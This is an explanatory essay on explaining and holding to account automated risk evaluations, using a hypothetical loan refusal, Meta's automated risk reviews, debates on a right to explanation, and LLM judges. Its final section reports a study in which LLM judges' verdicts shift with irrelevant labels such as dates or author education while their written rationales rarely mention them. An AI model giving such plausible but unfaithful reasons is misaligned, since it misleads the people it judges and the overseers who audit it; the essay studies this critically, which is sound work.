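# Explainability and Accountability for Automated Risk Evaluations in Human-Centred AI Governance

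## Automated risk evaluations and the people they involve

An automated risk evaluation is a machine's estimate of how likely or how serious a harm is. Banks use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, employers to screen job applications, and online platforms to decide which posts to remove. Explainability is the effort to make the estimates understandable to people. Accountability is, roughly, the obligation of whoever acts on them to answer for what happens. Whether explainability leads to accountability depends on what the machine does with a case and who needs the explanation, though policy documents often pair the two terms as though one brought the other.

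*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Systems in use often estimate only one of these. A credit score typically measures the probability of default, not how severe the consequences would be. A content filter may grade posts by severity without estimating the probability of harm.

### Evaluating people and evaluating AI systems

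Some automated risk evaluations assess a person, such as a borrower, benefit claimant or job applicant, or that person's case. The risk being evaluated is usually to the organisation, such as an unpaid loan or a fraudulent claim, but a mistaken verdict harms the person. A bank can therefore be satisfied with a model that some applicants have good reason to complain about.

Other evaluations are about an AI system, a product or a piece of text. For example, a company may assess whether a planned feature endangers children or whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The results also affect people, indirectly but often in large numbers.

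Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a well-documented example. Until 2025, human reviewers carried out almost all of its checks on new features. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the conditions for launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those conditions. Meta disputed this account. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, as saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". Sherman said that staff write down in advance the decisions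 that need no discussion, and software applies them. Protti (2026), the company's compliance chief for products, later wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts check it, in a programme of tens of thousands of reviews a year.

The reporters and the company agree on much of how the process works. They disagree about whether a person who writes a rule has also decided the cases to which it is later applied. Neither Sherman nor Protti names the kind of model involved, so it would be rash to assume that large language models do all of this work.

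### One loan application, two machines

Suppose Ms Varga asks a bank to lend her €12,000. She spends 35% of her income on debt repayments, missed two payments in the past two years, and has been in her job for one year.

A fitted scoring model starts from past loans whose outcome the bank knows. Its builders choose a fixed list of inputs, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the loans people repaid from the loans they did not. For a new applicant the model then does arithmetic. With made-up weights, it might be:

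z = −3.0 + 0.04 × (debt share, in %) + 0.5 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For Ms Varga, z is −3.0 + 1.4 + 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 33%. The bank's cut-off is 25%, so the result is a refusal. The bank chose that cut-off based on how much loss it will bear, rather than deriving it from the model fitting.

Banks' real models are usually harder to interpret. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an article for the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, reports on workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Models built from decision trees dominated. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs, and a model may add up hundreds of trees, so there is no short list of weights to inspect. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after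 deployment, so the same form should get the same score until someone refits the model. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of writing how to continue a text. Researchers call an LLM used for assessment an LLM judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a language model that evaluates other models or user inputs against predefined criteria. At a bank, for example, someone writes the criteria in ordinary sentences, and software adds the text of the case below them. The model continues the text, often with some reasoning and then a label, and the software extracts the label and acts on it.

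OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an LLM that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Older content classifiers have to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, so they must be retrained when the policy changes, whereas the LLM only needs the edited text. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The LLM is also slow and expensive enough to run that, in areas such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and passes on only the content they flag.

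Such an evaluator could assess Ms Varga's case. The bank might instruct it to refuse where the record suggests a serious risk of missed payments, and to take account of any convincing explanation. In a letter on file, she explains that her employer closed, that she missed two payments while looking for work, and that she has paid on time since. The output is "high risk, refuse", and the two sentences of reasons state that recent arrears and a short time in the job outweigh an explanation she did not support with documents.

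This refusal is harder to explain than the scoring model's, partly because nobody can usefully list the inputs. The scoring model had three, and Ms Varga's surname was not one of them. The LLM takes the whole text of the file as input, including her name, her spelling and the order in which she tells the story. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for LLMs, draws the same contrast between older models, which can often be explained through fixed features or rules, and LLMs, which generate text by probability from unlabelled internal representations.

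The bank's wording matters too. Terms such as "serious" risk and "convincing" explanation leave open how bad the risk must be and who must be convinced. Gajcin and colleagues point out that LLM judges are sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and often work from loose criteria such as "harmfulness". In their example, a judge labels the question "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" as harmful, although Minecraft is a video game, because the criterion made no exception for fiction. The fault there was in the instruction, which the model had followed. In a scoring model, the comparable fault would be in the past data or the choice of inputs, where few outsiders would think to look.

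And the LLM's output includes reasons, which a bare score never does.

### Explaining the refusal

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, compares a case with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the inputs. If the bank's average applicant spends 25% of income on debts, has 0.4 missed payments and has been in the job for six years, the baseline z is −2.4, a default probability of 8%. Ms Varga's z is 1.7 higher. Her missed payments account for 0.8 of that, her short time in the job for 0.5 and her debts for 0.4. In a weighted sum like this one, each share is the input's difference from the average multiplied by its weight. For tree models, SHAP must average each input's effect over the different possible orders of adding the inputs.

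LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For text, it removes words. Gajcin and colleagues illustrate it with an automated judge that wrongly labelled as harmful a question about cutting the heads off some fish for cooking. LIME identified "cut off" as pushing the judge towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" as pushing it towards "harmless".

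A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The scoring model would put Ms Varga at 23% if she had missed one payment instead of two, and at 24% if her debts were 24% of her income instead of 35%. The bank would lend to her in either case. Both explanations are true, so someone has to choose which one to give her. Both may be useless to her. She cannot undo a missed payment, and whether the bank recorded it correctly is a separate question. To find counterfactuals for the LLM, one would have to rewrite the letter and run the system again, and there is no limit to the possible rewrites.

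A written rationale is an LLM evaluator's explanation of its own verdict. Ms Varga could read hers without help. But the same system generates both the verdict and the rationale, and the rationale may not name the factors that led to the verdict. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. Herrera stresses that LLMs can generate plausible explanations that are not faithful.

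An LLM can also be used to explain another model's decision. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, using three LLMs, since superseded, and data from the American lender LendingClub. Under tightly controlled prompts, the LLMs reliably reproduced the ranking of inputs given by SHAP and by the credit risk models' own coefficients. When the LLMs had to produce explanations on their own, the match was limited. A person refused credit cannot tell from a fluent letter whether its explanation is based on a sound attribution or on none.

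All these methods explain one case at a time, from outside the model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such local explanation from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computation inside the model, and describes both as being at an early stage for LLMs.

### Where LLMs already evaluate risk

The strongest evidence comes from content moderation. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, an internal model related to its published one, to check the output of its image and video generators and block unsafe material as it appears. In some launches around 2025, the company devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. Meta stated in a 2025 report, quoted by Allyn and Bond, that LLMs were beginning to outperform humans in selected policy areas, and that it also used them to screen some posts it was highly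 confident broke no rules.

It is less clear how widely lenders use LLMs. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for banks, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, including tools that group customers or summarise documents. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviewed 60 papers from 2020 to 2025, but practice seems to lag behind research. *LendNova* (2026), which proposes a language-model system for raw credit-bureau records, says the use of LLMs to predict credit risk is still limited because prompted models are often inconsistent or poorly calibrated. (If a model is well calibrated, about a third of the borrowers it gives a 33% chance of default do default.) The EBA's spring 2026 *Risk Assessment Questionnaire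 (RAQ)* asks banks whether they use general-purpose AI, a category that includes LLMs, to assess creditworthiness, detect fraud and profile customer risk, which suggests the agency thinks these uses are worth tracking. For now, a European borrower in Ms Varga's position is probably assessed by a tree model, perhaps with an LLM handling some of the paperwork.

### What "human-centred" means

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and routines by which people steer the development and use of AI. Nearly everyone involved wants it to be human-centred, or "human-centric".

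The EU's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 1*. *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, as listed on ai-act-law.eu, adds that AI should be a tool for people, with human well-being as its final aim. An EU expert group had already tied human-centric AI to human values and fundamental rights in 2019.

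Design researchers use "human-centred" in a more specific sense. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes frameworks by Ben Shneiderman and Wei Xu in which AI augments people instead of replacing them. Shneiderman put human control and machine autonomy on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. By that standard, a loan officer should be able to steer and overrule an automated credit evaluator. A fully automatic lender that respected every applicant's rights might therefore satisfy lawyers without being human-centred in this sense.

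In their literature review *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) list automation and AI autonomy alongside augmentation as purposes of human-centred AI, so the term excludes little. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that all AI is necessarily human-centred because it takes over some human cognitive work and often hides the people who keep it running. For Guest, the useful question is whether a given system enhances, replaces or displaces human skill. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that the literature treats the human as an individual and neglects political life.

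*Human-centricity in AI governance* objects that policy papers borrowed the idea from product design, where the human is a user, and gave public bodies little they could put into practice. This objection matters most for risk evaluation, where the person being evaluated may not be the user. In Ms Varga's case, the loan officer is the one who uses the bank's model. A fairly modest demand survives the criticism, which is that the people affected by a verdict and those who operate the system should be able to understand the verdict, question it and have errors corrected.

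### Who is involved

The developer builds the system. The AI Act uses the term "provider", which also covers a body that has a system built and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as the bank does here. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and deployer. LLM evaluators divide authorship in a new way, because a developer trains the model but the deployer's definitions and thresholds guide the classification, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Ms Varga's refusal may therefore have depended on the bank's own wording, such as its use of "serious".

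The human reviewer, such as a loan officer, looks at the verdict before or after it takes effect and may have the power to change it. A regulator is a public authority that enforces rules, such as the banking supervisor or the national market surveillance authority under the AI Act. An auditor, who may be internal or external to the organisation, checks the system against a standard and reports the result, but usually cannot order anyone to act.

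The affected person is someone whose treatment depends on the evaluation, whether or not they use the system. This person is hard to place in lists of audiences for explanations. Herrera adopts a list of developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. A refused applicant does not clearly fit any of these groups, although Herrera elsewhere cites a loan applicant as someone who needs reasons to challenge an outcome. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use a better category, "indirect stakeholders", with the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with an LLM.

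Herrera also adopts a definition under which AI is explainable only relative to an audience. In the loan case, for example, a table of SHAP values might help the developer find a faulty input but mean nothing to Ms Varga. Yet she may be the only person involved who knows whether she missed those two payments.

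## What accountability is and whether it needs explanations

Ms Varga's knowledge of her own payments can change the outcome only if somebody has to listen to her. Whether somebody has to is a question of accountability, a word people now use for almost any good quality in an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower one.

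For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a court, parliament, auditor, professional body or journalist. The forum need not be the actor's superior; courts, for example, judge ministers they did not appoint.

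Under Bovens's definition, a press release is not an account, because nobody can interrogate it. Consulting the public before a decision is not accountability either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Nor is controlling people through orders and budgets, which doesn't require them to justify anything. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The definition avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still obtains redress. Bovens was writing about public bodies in Europe, but the actor could also be a bank.

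### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Suppose the bank wrongly counted one of Ms Varga's two missed payments. Her previous lender had agreed in advance to postpone that payment, and with only one missed payment the scoring model would have approved her.

A bank can be transparent, employ people who feel responsible, and meet its legal liabilities without being accountable. It might publish its model's weights, cut-off and error rates, while nobody there has to answer questions about Ms Varga's file. The head of the credit department might feel responsible for keeping accurate records and feel bad about the error, though no one can call on her to explain it. The law might make the bank pay a fixed sum for every wrong entry, whoever was at fault, and an insurer could then send Ms Varga the money without an explanation.

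Suppose instead that an ombudsman summons the bank to a closed hearing. The bank has to explain how it records postponed payments, and it sends someone who played no part in the refusal. The ombudsman finds the procedure inadequate and may refer the bank to its supervisor. The public learns nothing, Ms Varga gets no money, and nobody finds out which employee made the mistake. This is still accountability in Bovens's sense, though Ms Varga might reasonably prefer the insurer's cheque.

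### Five tests of an explanation

An explanation helps to hold an actor to account only if the forum can use it to perform its own role. Five tests for this follow from the definition of accountability.

1. The explanation is true of this decision. The actor must account for its own conduct, so the explanation has to name what in fact led to this refusal. A general rule is enough if the bank really applied it here.
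2. It states reasons that someone can hold against a standard. The actor has to justify its conduct as well as describe it, and the forum needs a law, a policy or a moral norm to judge it by.
3. Someone other than its author can check it. A forum that can only ask for the same statement again has no real power to question the actor.
4. It suits its forum. An account goes to a particular body, which must be able to understand it and use it for the judgement it has to make.
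5. It points to someone who must answer. Otherwise there is nobody to question and nobody to face the consequences.

The SHAP figures for Ms Varga's refusal correctly show that her missed payments added 0.8 to the score, but they don't show whether a bank ought to count a payment that the lender agreed to postpone. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* similarly separates causal explanations from justifications, which defend an outcome by reference to a norm. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) criticises current methods for concentrating on description. Administrative law has long required more than description, and *Reasoned A(I)dministration* treats the duty to give reasons in EU law as one of the controls on public power.

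Suiting the forum is hard because most organisations answer to several forums. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums ask for different information and apply different criteria, so a bank can satisfy its auditor with validation statistics that are useless to a customer.

### Many hands

Accountability requires pointing to someone, which is difficult when many people contributed to a decision. This is known as the problem of many hands. A developer fitted the model, a committee chose the 25% cut-off, someone entered the postponed payment as missed, and a loan officer sent the letter. If the evaluator is an LLM, someone also wrote "serious risk" into its instructions. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and sets out four ways for a forum to proceed.

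A forum can hold the organisation to account, so that it doesn't have to work out who did what. It can call the most senior person to account first and let each superior deal with the people below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick but usually unjust, because it treats the statistician who processed some data the same as the director who gave the order. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation.

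Automated evaluation makes that knowledge harder to get. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a decision-maker who relied on an opaque system can blame the system, and then no one may be able to say why it erred. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is ever really missing in such cases. A forum can proceed without an answer by treating the refusal as the bank's act and leaving the bank to sort out responsibility among its own staff and suppliers. This works less well if the supplier made the important choices. Pamuk notes that government agencies often depend on outside AI experts, who fit poorly into existing lines of accountability.

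### The argument for a right to explanation

On Bovens's definition, accountability trivially needs explanations, since explaining is part of it. But the bank has to explain its own conduct, and it does not follow that anyone must be able to explain how a model got from Ms Varga's file to a verdict. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether something else could replace that explanation.

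Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the best-developed argument that people are owed explanations. It rests on a view of rights, taken from T. M. Scanlon, as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. In outline:

- People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within institutions that are hierarchical and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
- Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
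- Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
- Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.
- Therefore people have a right to explanations from those institutions.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to present one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's life around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh illustrates its absence with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so cannot contest it and could not have avoided it. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy where an institution coerces them or distributes goods they can hardly do without, which plausibly include credit. This interest gives them no claim to an explanation of low-stakes decisions, and some decisions need little explaining anyway. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners*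 (2025), for example, a simple description is enough when a camera records a driver passing a red light.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that explanations are necessary and that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and failed to get any of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint without an explanation. But most applicants with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known that there was anything to complain about. People need to know why a feature is supposed to be relevant before they can recognise that it should not count.

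For accountability, Vredenburgh asks only that the decision-maker state the relevant rules and the reasons for them at a high level, without having to reconstruct each computation. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how this can be enough. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Somebody who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work, and nothing in the other six, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights in which they had properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case. The rule was simple and the system did apply it, so the general explanation was also true of each decision.

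Others argue for a similar right on different grounds. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base it on trust. Seth Lazar, whose work Buijsman discusses, bases it on the conditions under which power is democratically legitimate. Legal scholars have tended to ask what existing law already requires. Pamuk places Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017) among these scholars, who often conclude that quite minimal explanations would satisfy the rules on due process and discrimination. Such explanations may still not give people what Vredenburgh thinks they need.

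### Is proven reliability enough?

Alex London argued in 2019 that an accurate system can be used without an explanation, at least in medicine. Doctors have long used treatments without anyone understanding why they work, and patients are harmed if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Buijsman groups this argument with several similar ones. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a recommended dose of chemotherapy if a reliable process produced it. In their view, reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable whatever its score, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call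 explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer to face the trade-offs directly.

In reply, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what matter, but points out that a person usually makes the final decision in risky settings, and a more accurate system does not always lead to more accurate decisions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they mostly kept to their own answers when the AI disagreed. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate tool did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

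These results count against judging a system only by the model's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, and concludes that these methods do not yet make systems understandable. That may well be right, but then the case for explanations rests on a few studies in which explanations designed for the task made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results even after all this is taken into account, there is no outcome-based argument against it. Much of the criticism about reliance would not apply to a bank that removed the loan officer altogether.

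It would still have to deal with its errors. People who dispute a decision need to see the data or know the reasoning, depending on which they think is wrong. Vredenburgh's right also does not depend on average results, because an institution has to be justifiable to each person under it. A low error rate does little to justify the institution to someone it has judged wrongly.

### The double standard

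People are not very good at explaining their decisions either. A loan officer may refuse Ms Varga because of her accent and sincerely believe the reason was her job history. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) report the worry that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than traditional decision-making and distort the design of institutions. They cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019), among others, for this worry.

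Vredenburgh replies that the right to an explanation also covers decisions made by people. A bureaucracy can be as opaque as a neural network, and its officials owe explanations for the same reasons. Under existing guidance, British employers should have clear disciplinary rules and record why they acted. Buijsman adds that a person's account of a decision gives others something to evaluate, even if the account is imperfect.

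The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete causal history from a machine but accepts a sentence from a manager. It does not show that a bank may offer less accountability when it automates. A forum can question a loan officer, compare her answer with her other decisions and penalise her if she lied. It cannot penalise a model, so a bank that replaces her with one has to supply a person who can answer in her place, and that only keeps the old standard. There is some reason to ask for more, since a fault in the model affects everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only her own customers.

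### The burden on institutions

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three difficulties with explaining automated decisions. First, complex systems may not yield reliable information about which factors made a difference to a decision. Second, even when they do, the person may need to know why a factor matters. If a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, the fairness of the refusal is affected by whether that history matters because it indicates responsible borrowing or only because it is associated with wealth. This is a question about reasons, which an automated system does not have. Third, finding out the reasons of the companies behind these systems would require more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever faced. Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead.

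In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) likewise argue that in most cases the supposed right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

The point about missing reasons seems correct about software, but people chose to use the length of a loan history, and they can say why. Taylor allows that a system might have reasons "by proxy", through the organisation that uses it, but objects that organisations tend to keep those reasons secret. But a duty of accountability exists to end such secrecy. On cost, Vredenburgh replies that high-level rules are much cheaper to provide than a personalised reconstruction of each case. Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures only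 in some high-stakes settings.

Pamuk applies the demand for explanation entirely to the system as a whole: why it exists, what its makers designed it to optimise, how well it does that, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show students the evidence against them or explain how officials used the tool. A list of the phrases the tool weighs most heavily would satisfy some curiosity, but it would not explain why the government treats such posts as grounds for revoking a visa, or who should answer for the mistakes.

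A system-level account can still miss errors in individual cases, which is why Karlan and Kugelberg's rare cases matter. Statistics on refusals would probably not reveal Ms Varga's postponed payment, but access to her file would, so she may need her data more than an explanation. Her file would not reveal an error in how the evaluator weighed correct data, however, and it is hard to be confident that such errors are rare when nobody can see them.

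### Explanations that laypeople cannot use

Grote and Paulo (2025), as Huang and Grote summarise them, argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that we cannot assume ordinary people have these. The objection is serious for explanations a bank sends to applicants, but it does not apply to explanations for a regulator or an auditor.

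As a remedy, Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates, a role Behm's father in effect filled. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An advocate who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no individual could.

But an expert who translates an explanation decides what to leave out. Pamuk warns that making people depend on AI specialists shifts power to those specialists, who have their own interests and are often the companies that built the system. So the advocates would need to be independent of the deployer, and someone would have to pay them. Vredenburgh thinks the cost is tolerable, largely because an advocate's knowledge of how an institution works serves many clients. That is plausible for a welfare office, but less obviously so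 for every lender and employer.

### An accurate evaluator and an articulate one

Two hypothetical evaluators each decide 1,000 loan applications. The first is right 98% of the time, but not even its developer can explain any of its verdicts. The second is right 85% of the time and gives clear reasons, which we assume for now are its actual reasons.

The first system makes 20 mistakes and the second makes 150. For the second to do as well, people would have to find and reverse 130 of its mistakes, or 87% of them. Complaints are unlikely to achieve that, if only because nobody complains about a loan they should not have received. London's side therefore has the stronger argument about which system a bank should buy, unless many of the 150 mistakes have a common cause. For example, if the stated reasons show that the evaluator treats postponed payments as missed ones, a single complaint may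 lead the bank to fix all the mistakes that result.

The bank that uses the accurate evaluator is still partly accountable. It can show a supervisor how it tested the system and why it chose the cut-off, and name the executive who approved it. The supervisor can repeat the tests. However, the bank cannot explain why it refused a particular applicant, so it can account for using the evaluator but not for that decision. Buijsman suggests giving such a system a supporting role. For example, it might flag files for attention while a loan officer decides on grounds that she can state and defend without mentioning the system. The officer might still follow the flag without making her own judgment.

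If the second evaluator gives clear but false reasons, it still makes its 150 mistakes, and an applicant who complains is disputing reasons that had nothing to do with the verdict. An ombudsman who finds those reasons acceptable may close the case. This is worse for accountability than giving no reasons, since an applicant who receives none at least knows that they are missing.

### What LLM evaluators change

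LLM evaluators give more reason to think that opacity threatens people's ability to stand up for themselves, because a readable rationale can make it hard to notice that nobody knows what led to the verdict. Vredenburgh had already worried about simplified models that create an illusion of understanding.

They also make it harder to appeal to proven reliability, which requires a track record of verdicts compared with outcomes. Lenders can at least see whether the people they accept repay. A verdict that content is "harmful" or a letter is "convincing" can often be compared only with another person's opinion, and Buijsman notes that accuracy is difficult to determine in such evaluative settings. If a deployer rewrites the instructions, the existing track record also belongs to a different version of the system.

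A deployer's written criteria somewhat ease Taylor's difficulty about reasons, because they are reasons of a sort, put in ordinary language by people who can defend them. The bank could publish its instruction about serious risk, and a court could check it against the law. But publishing the instruction would not show whether the model followed it in a given case.

The premise about cost changes the most. An LLM can cheaply write every applicant a personal explanation that requires no statistics to read, which seems to answer the complaints about burdens and laypeople. However, Vredenburgh's claim that explanations of algorithms are cheap referred to techniques such as fitting a simpler model and testing whether it gives the same outputs on new cases. Asking the evaluator for its reasons doesn't test whether those reasons produced the verdict. The bank would still have to find that out, which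 may be expensive or, for some models, not yet possible.

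## Whether an LLM's stated reasons are its real ones

The evaluator's stated reasons for refusing Ms Varga were that her recent arrears and short time in the job outweighed an explanation she had not documented. Reading those reasons will not show whether they produced the refusal. But the bank can submit the same file to an LLM as often as it likes, change one detail, and compare the results, which it could not do with a loan officer.

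### What faithfulness means

A faithful rationale names the factors that produced the verdict. Roughly, a factor helped produce the verdict if changing it alone would change the verdict or make it less likely. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes an incomplete explanation, which omits a factor that influenced the answer, from an unsound one, which cites a factor that did not. Suppose the evaluator's rationale cites Ms Varga's arrears and her time in the job, but her surname also influenced the verdict. The rationale is incomplete, even if every statement in it is true. If her time in the job made no difference, it is also unsound. Incomplete rationales are harder to catch because nothing in the file contradicts them.

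Plausibility, accuracy and consistency are easy to mistake for faithfulness. A survey of customers would measure plausibility, which depends on the reader. Repayment data would measure the accuracy of the verdict. If Ms Varga would have defaulted, the refusal was correct even if her surname caused it. Running the file ten times would measure consistency, but an evaluator that marks down every foreign-sounding surname and always cites arrears is entirely consistent while giving a false reason.

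### Swapping the labels

The usual test is to change a factor that should not matter and keep everything else the same. If the verdict changes, the factor influenced it, and the tester checks whether the rationale mentioned that factor. For example, the bank could replace Ms Varga's surname with a common local one. If the evaluator now approves the loan, and the original rationale mentioned only arrears, that rationale was unfaithful. If it had mentioned the surname, it would have been faithful on this point, and the bank could have seen that it had a discrimination problem. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test covers only the factors somebody thought to change.

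Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. Each model received a factual question or a story prompt with two responses, and had to pick the better one and briefly explain why. The 100 factual pairs came from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations that Reddit users wrote for one another, and the 100 story pairs came from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

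The researchers placed one invented sentence about each response below the pair, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The six kinds of label gave the source (human, expert, LLM or unknown), the date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The models judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, so each condition had 100 verdicts per dataset. The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely continuation, which removes most random variation.

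The paper reports two rates. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. The verdict shift rate is described in two ways. In the text, it is the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. In the table captions, it is how often the model picks the first response under one labelling minus how often it does so under the other. The figures below follow the captions, because the tables contain negative numbers and a share cannot be negative. A positive number means the model favoured the label named first in the row.

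| Label | Model | Dataset | Verdict shift (points) | Acknowledgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30 | 0 |
| New over old | Llama 3 70B | ELI5 | 37 | 0 |
| New over old | Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 32 | 57 |
| New over old | Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 29 | 5 |
| New over old | Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 71 | 0 |
| Educated over uneducated | Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 74 | 13 |
| Human over LLM | Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | 45 | 1.5 |
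| Old author over young | Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 29 | 0 |
| Black over white | Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | −3 | 46 |

GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. Swapping the dates alone therefore changed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, and none of the rationales mentioned a date. The same was true of at least 71 story pairs with Claude 3 Haiku.

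Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in more than half of its rationales on ELI5, yet its verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's, so acknowledging the influence did not reduce it. On the stories, its verdicts shifted by almost the same amount, but it almost never mentioned the date. A bank therefore could not test whether an evaluator acknowledges influences on one kind of case and assume the result holds for another. Across all the labels, the average shift was about 18 points for the factual answers and 23 for the stories, while the average acknowledgment rate fell from 10% for the factual answers to 2% for the stories. Judging whether a letter is "convincing", as the bank asks, is probably closer to judging a story than a factual answer.

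Gender labels had little effect in either dataset, with shifts between −6 and 4 points, and no rationale mentioned them. Ethnicity labels also had small and inconsistent effects, although rationales from Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B often mentioned them on ELI5. A rationale can mention a label that had no effect, so the acknowledgment rate, which counts mentions, does not by itself measure faithfulness.

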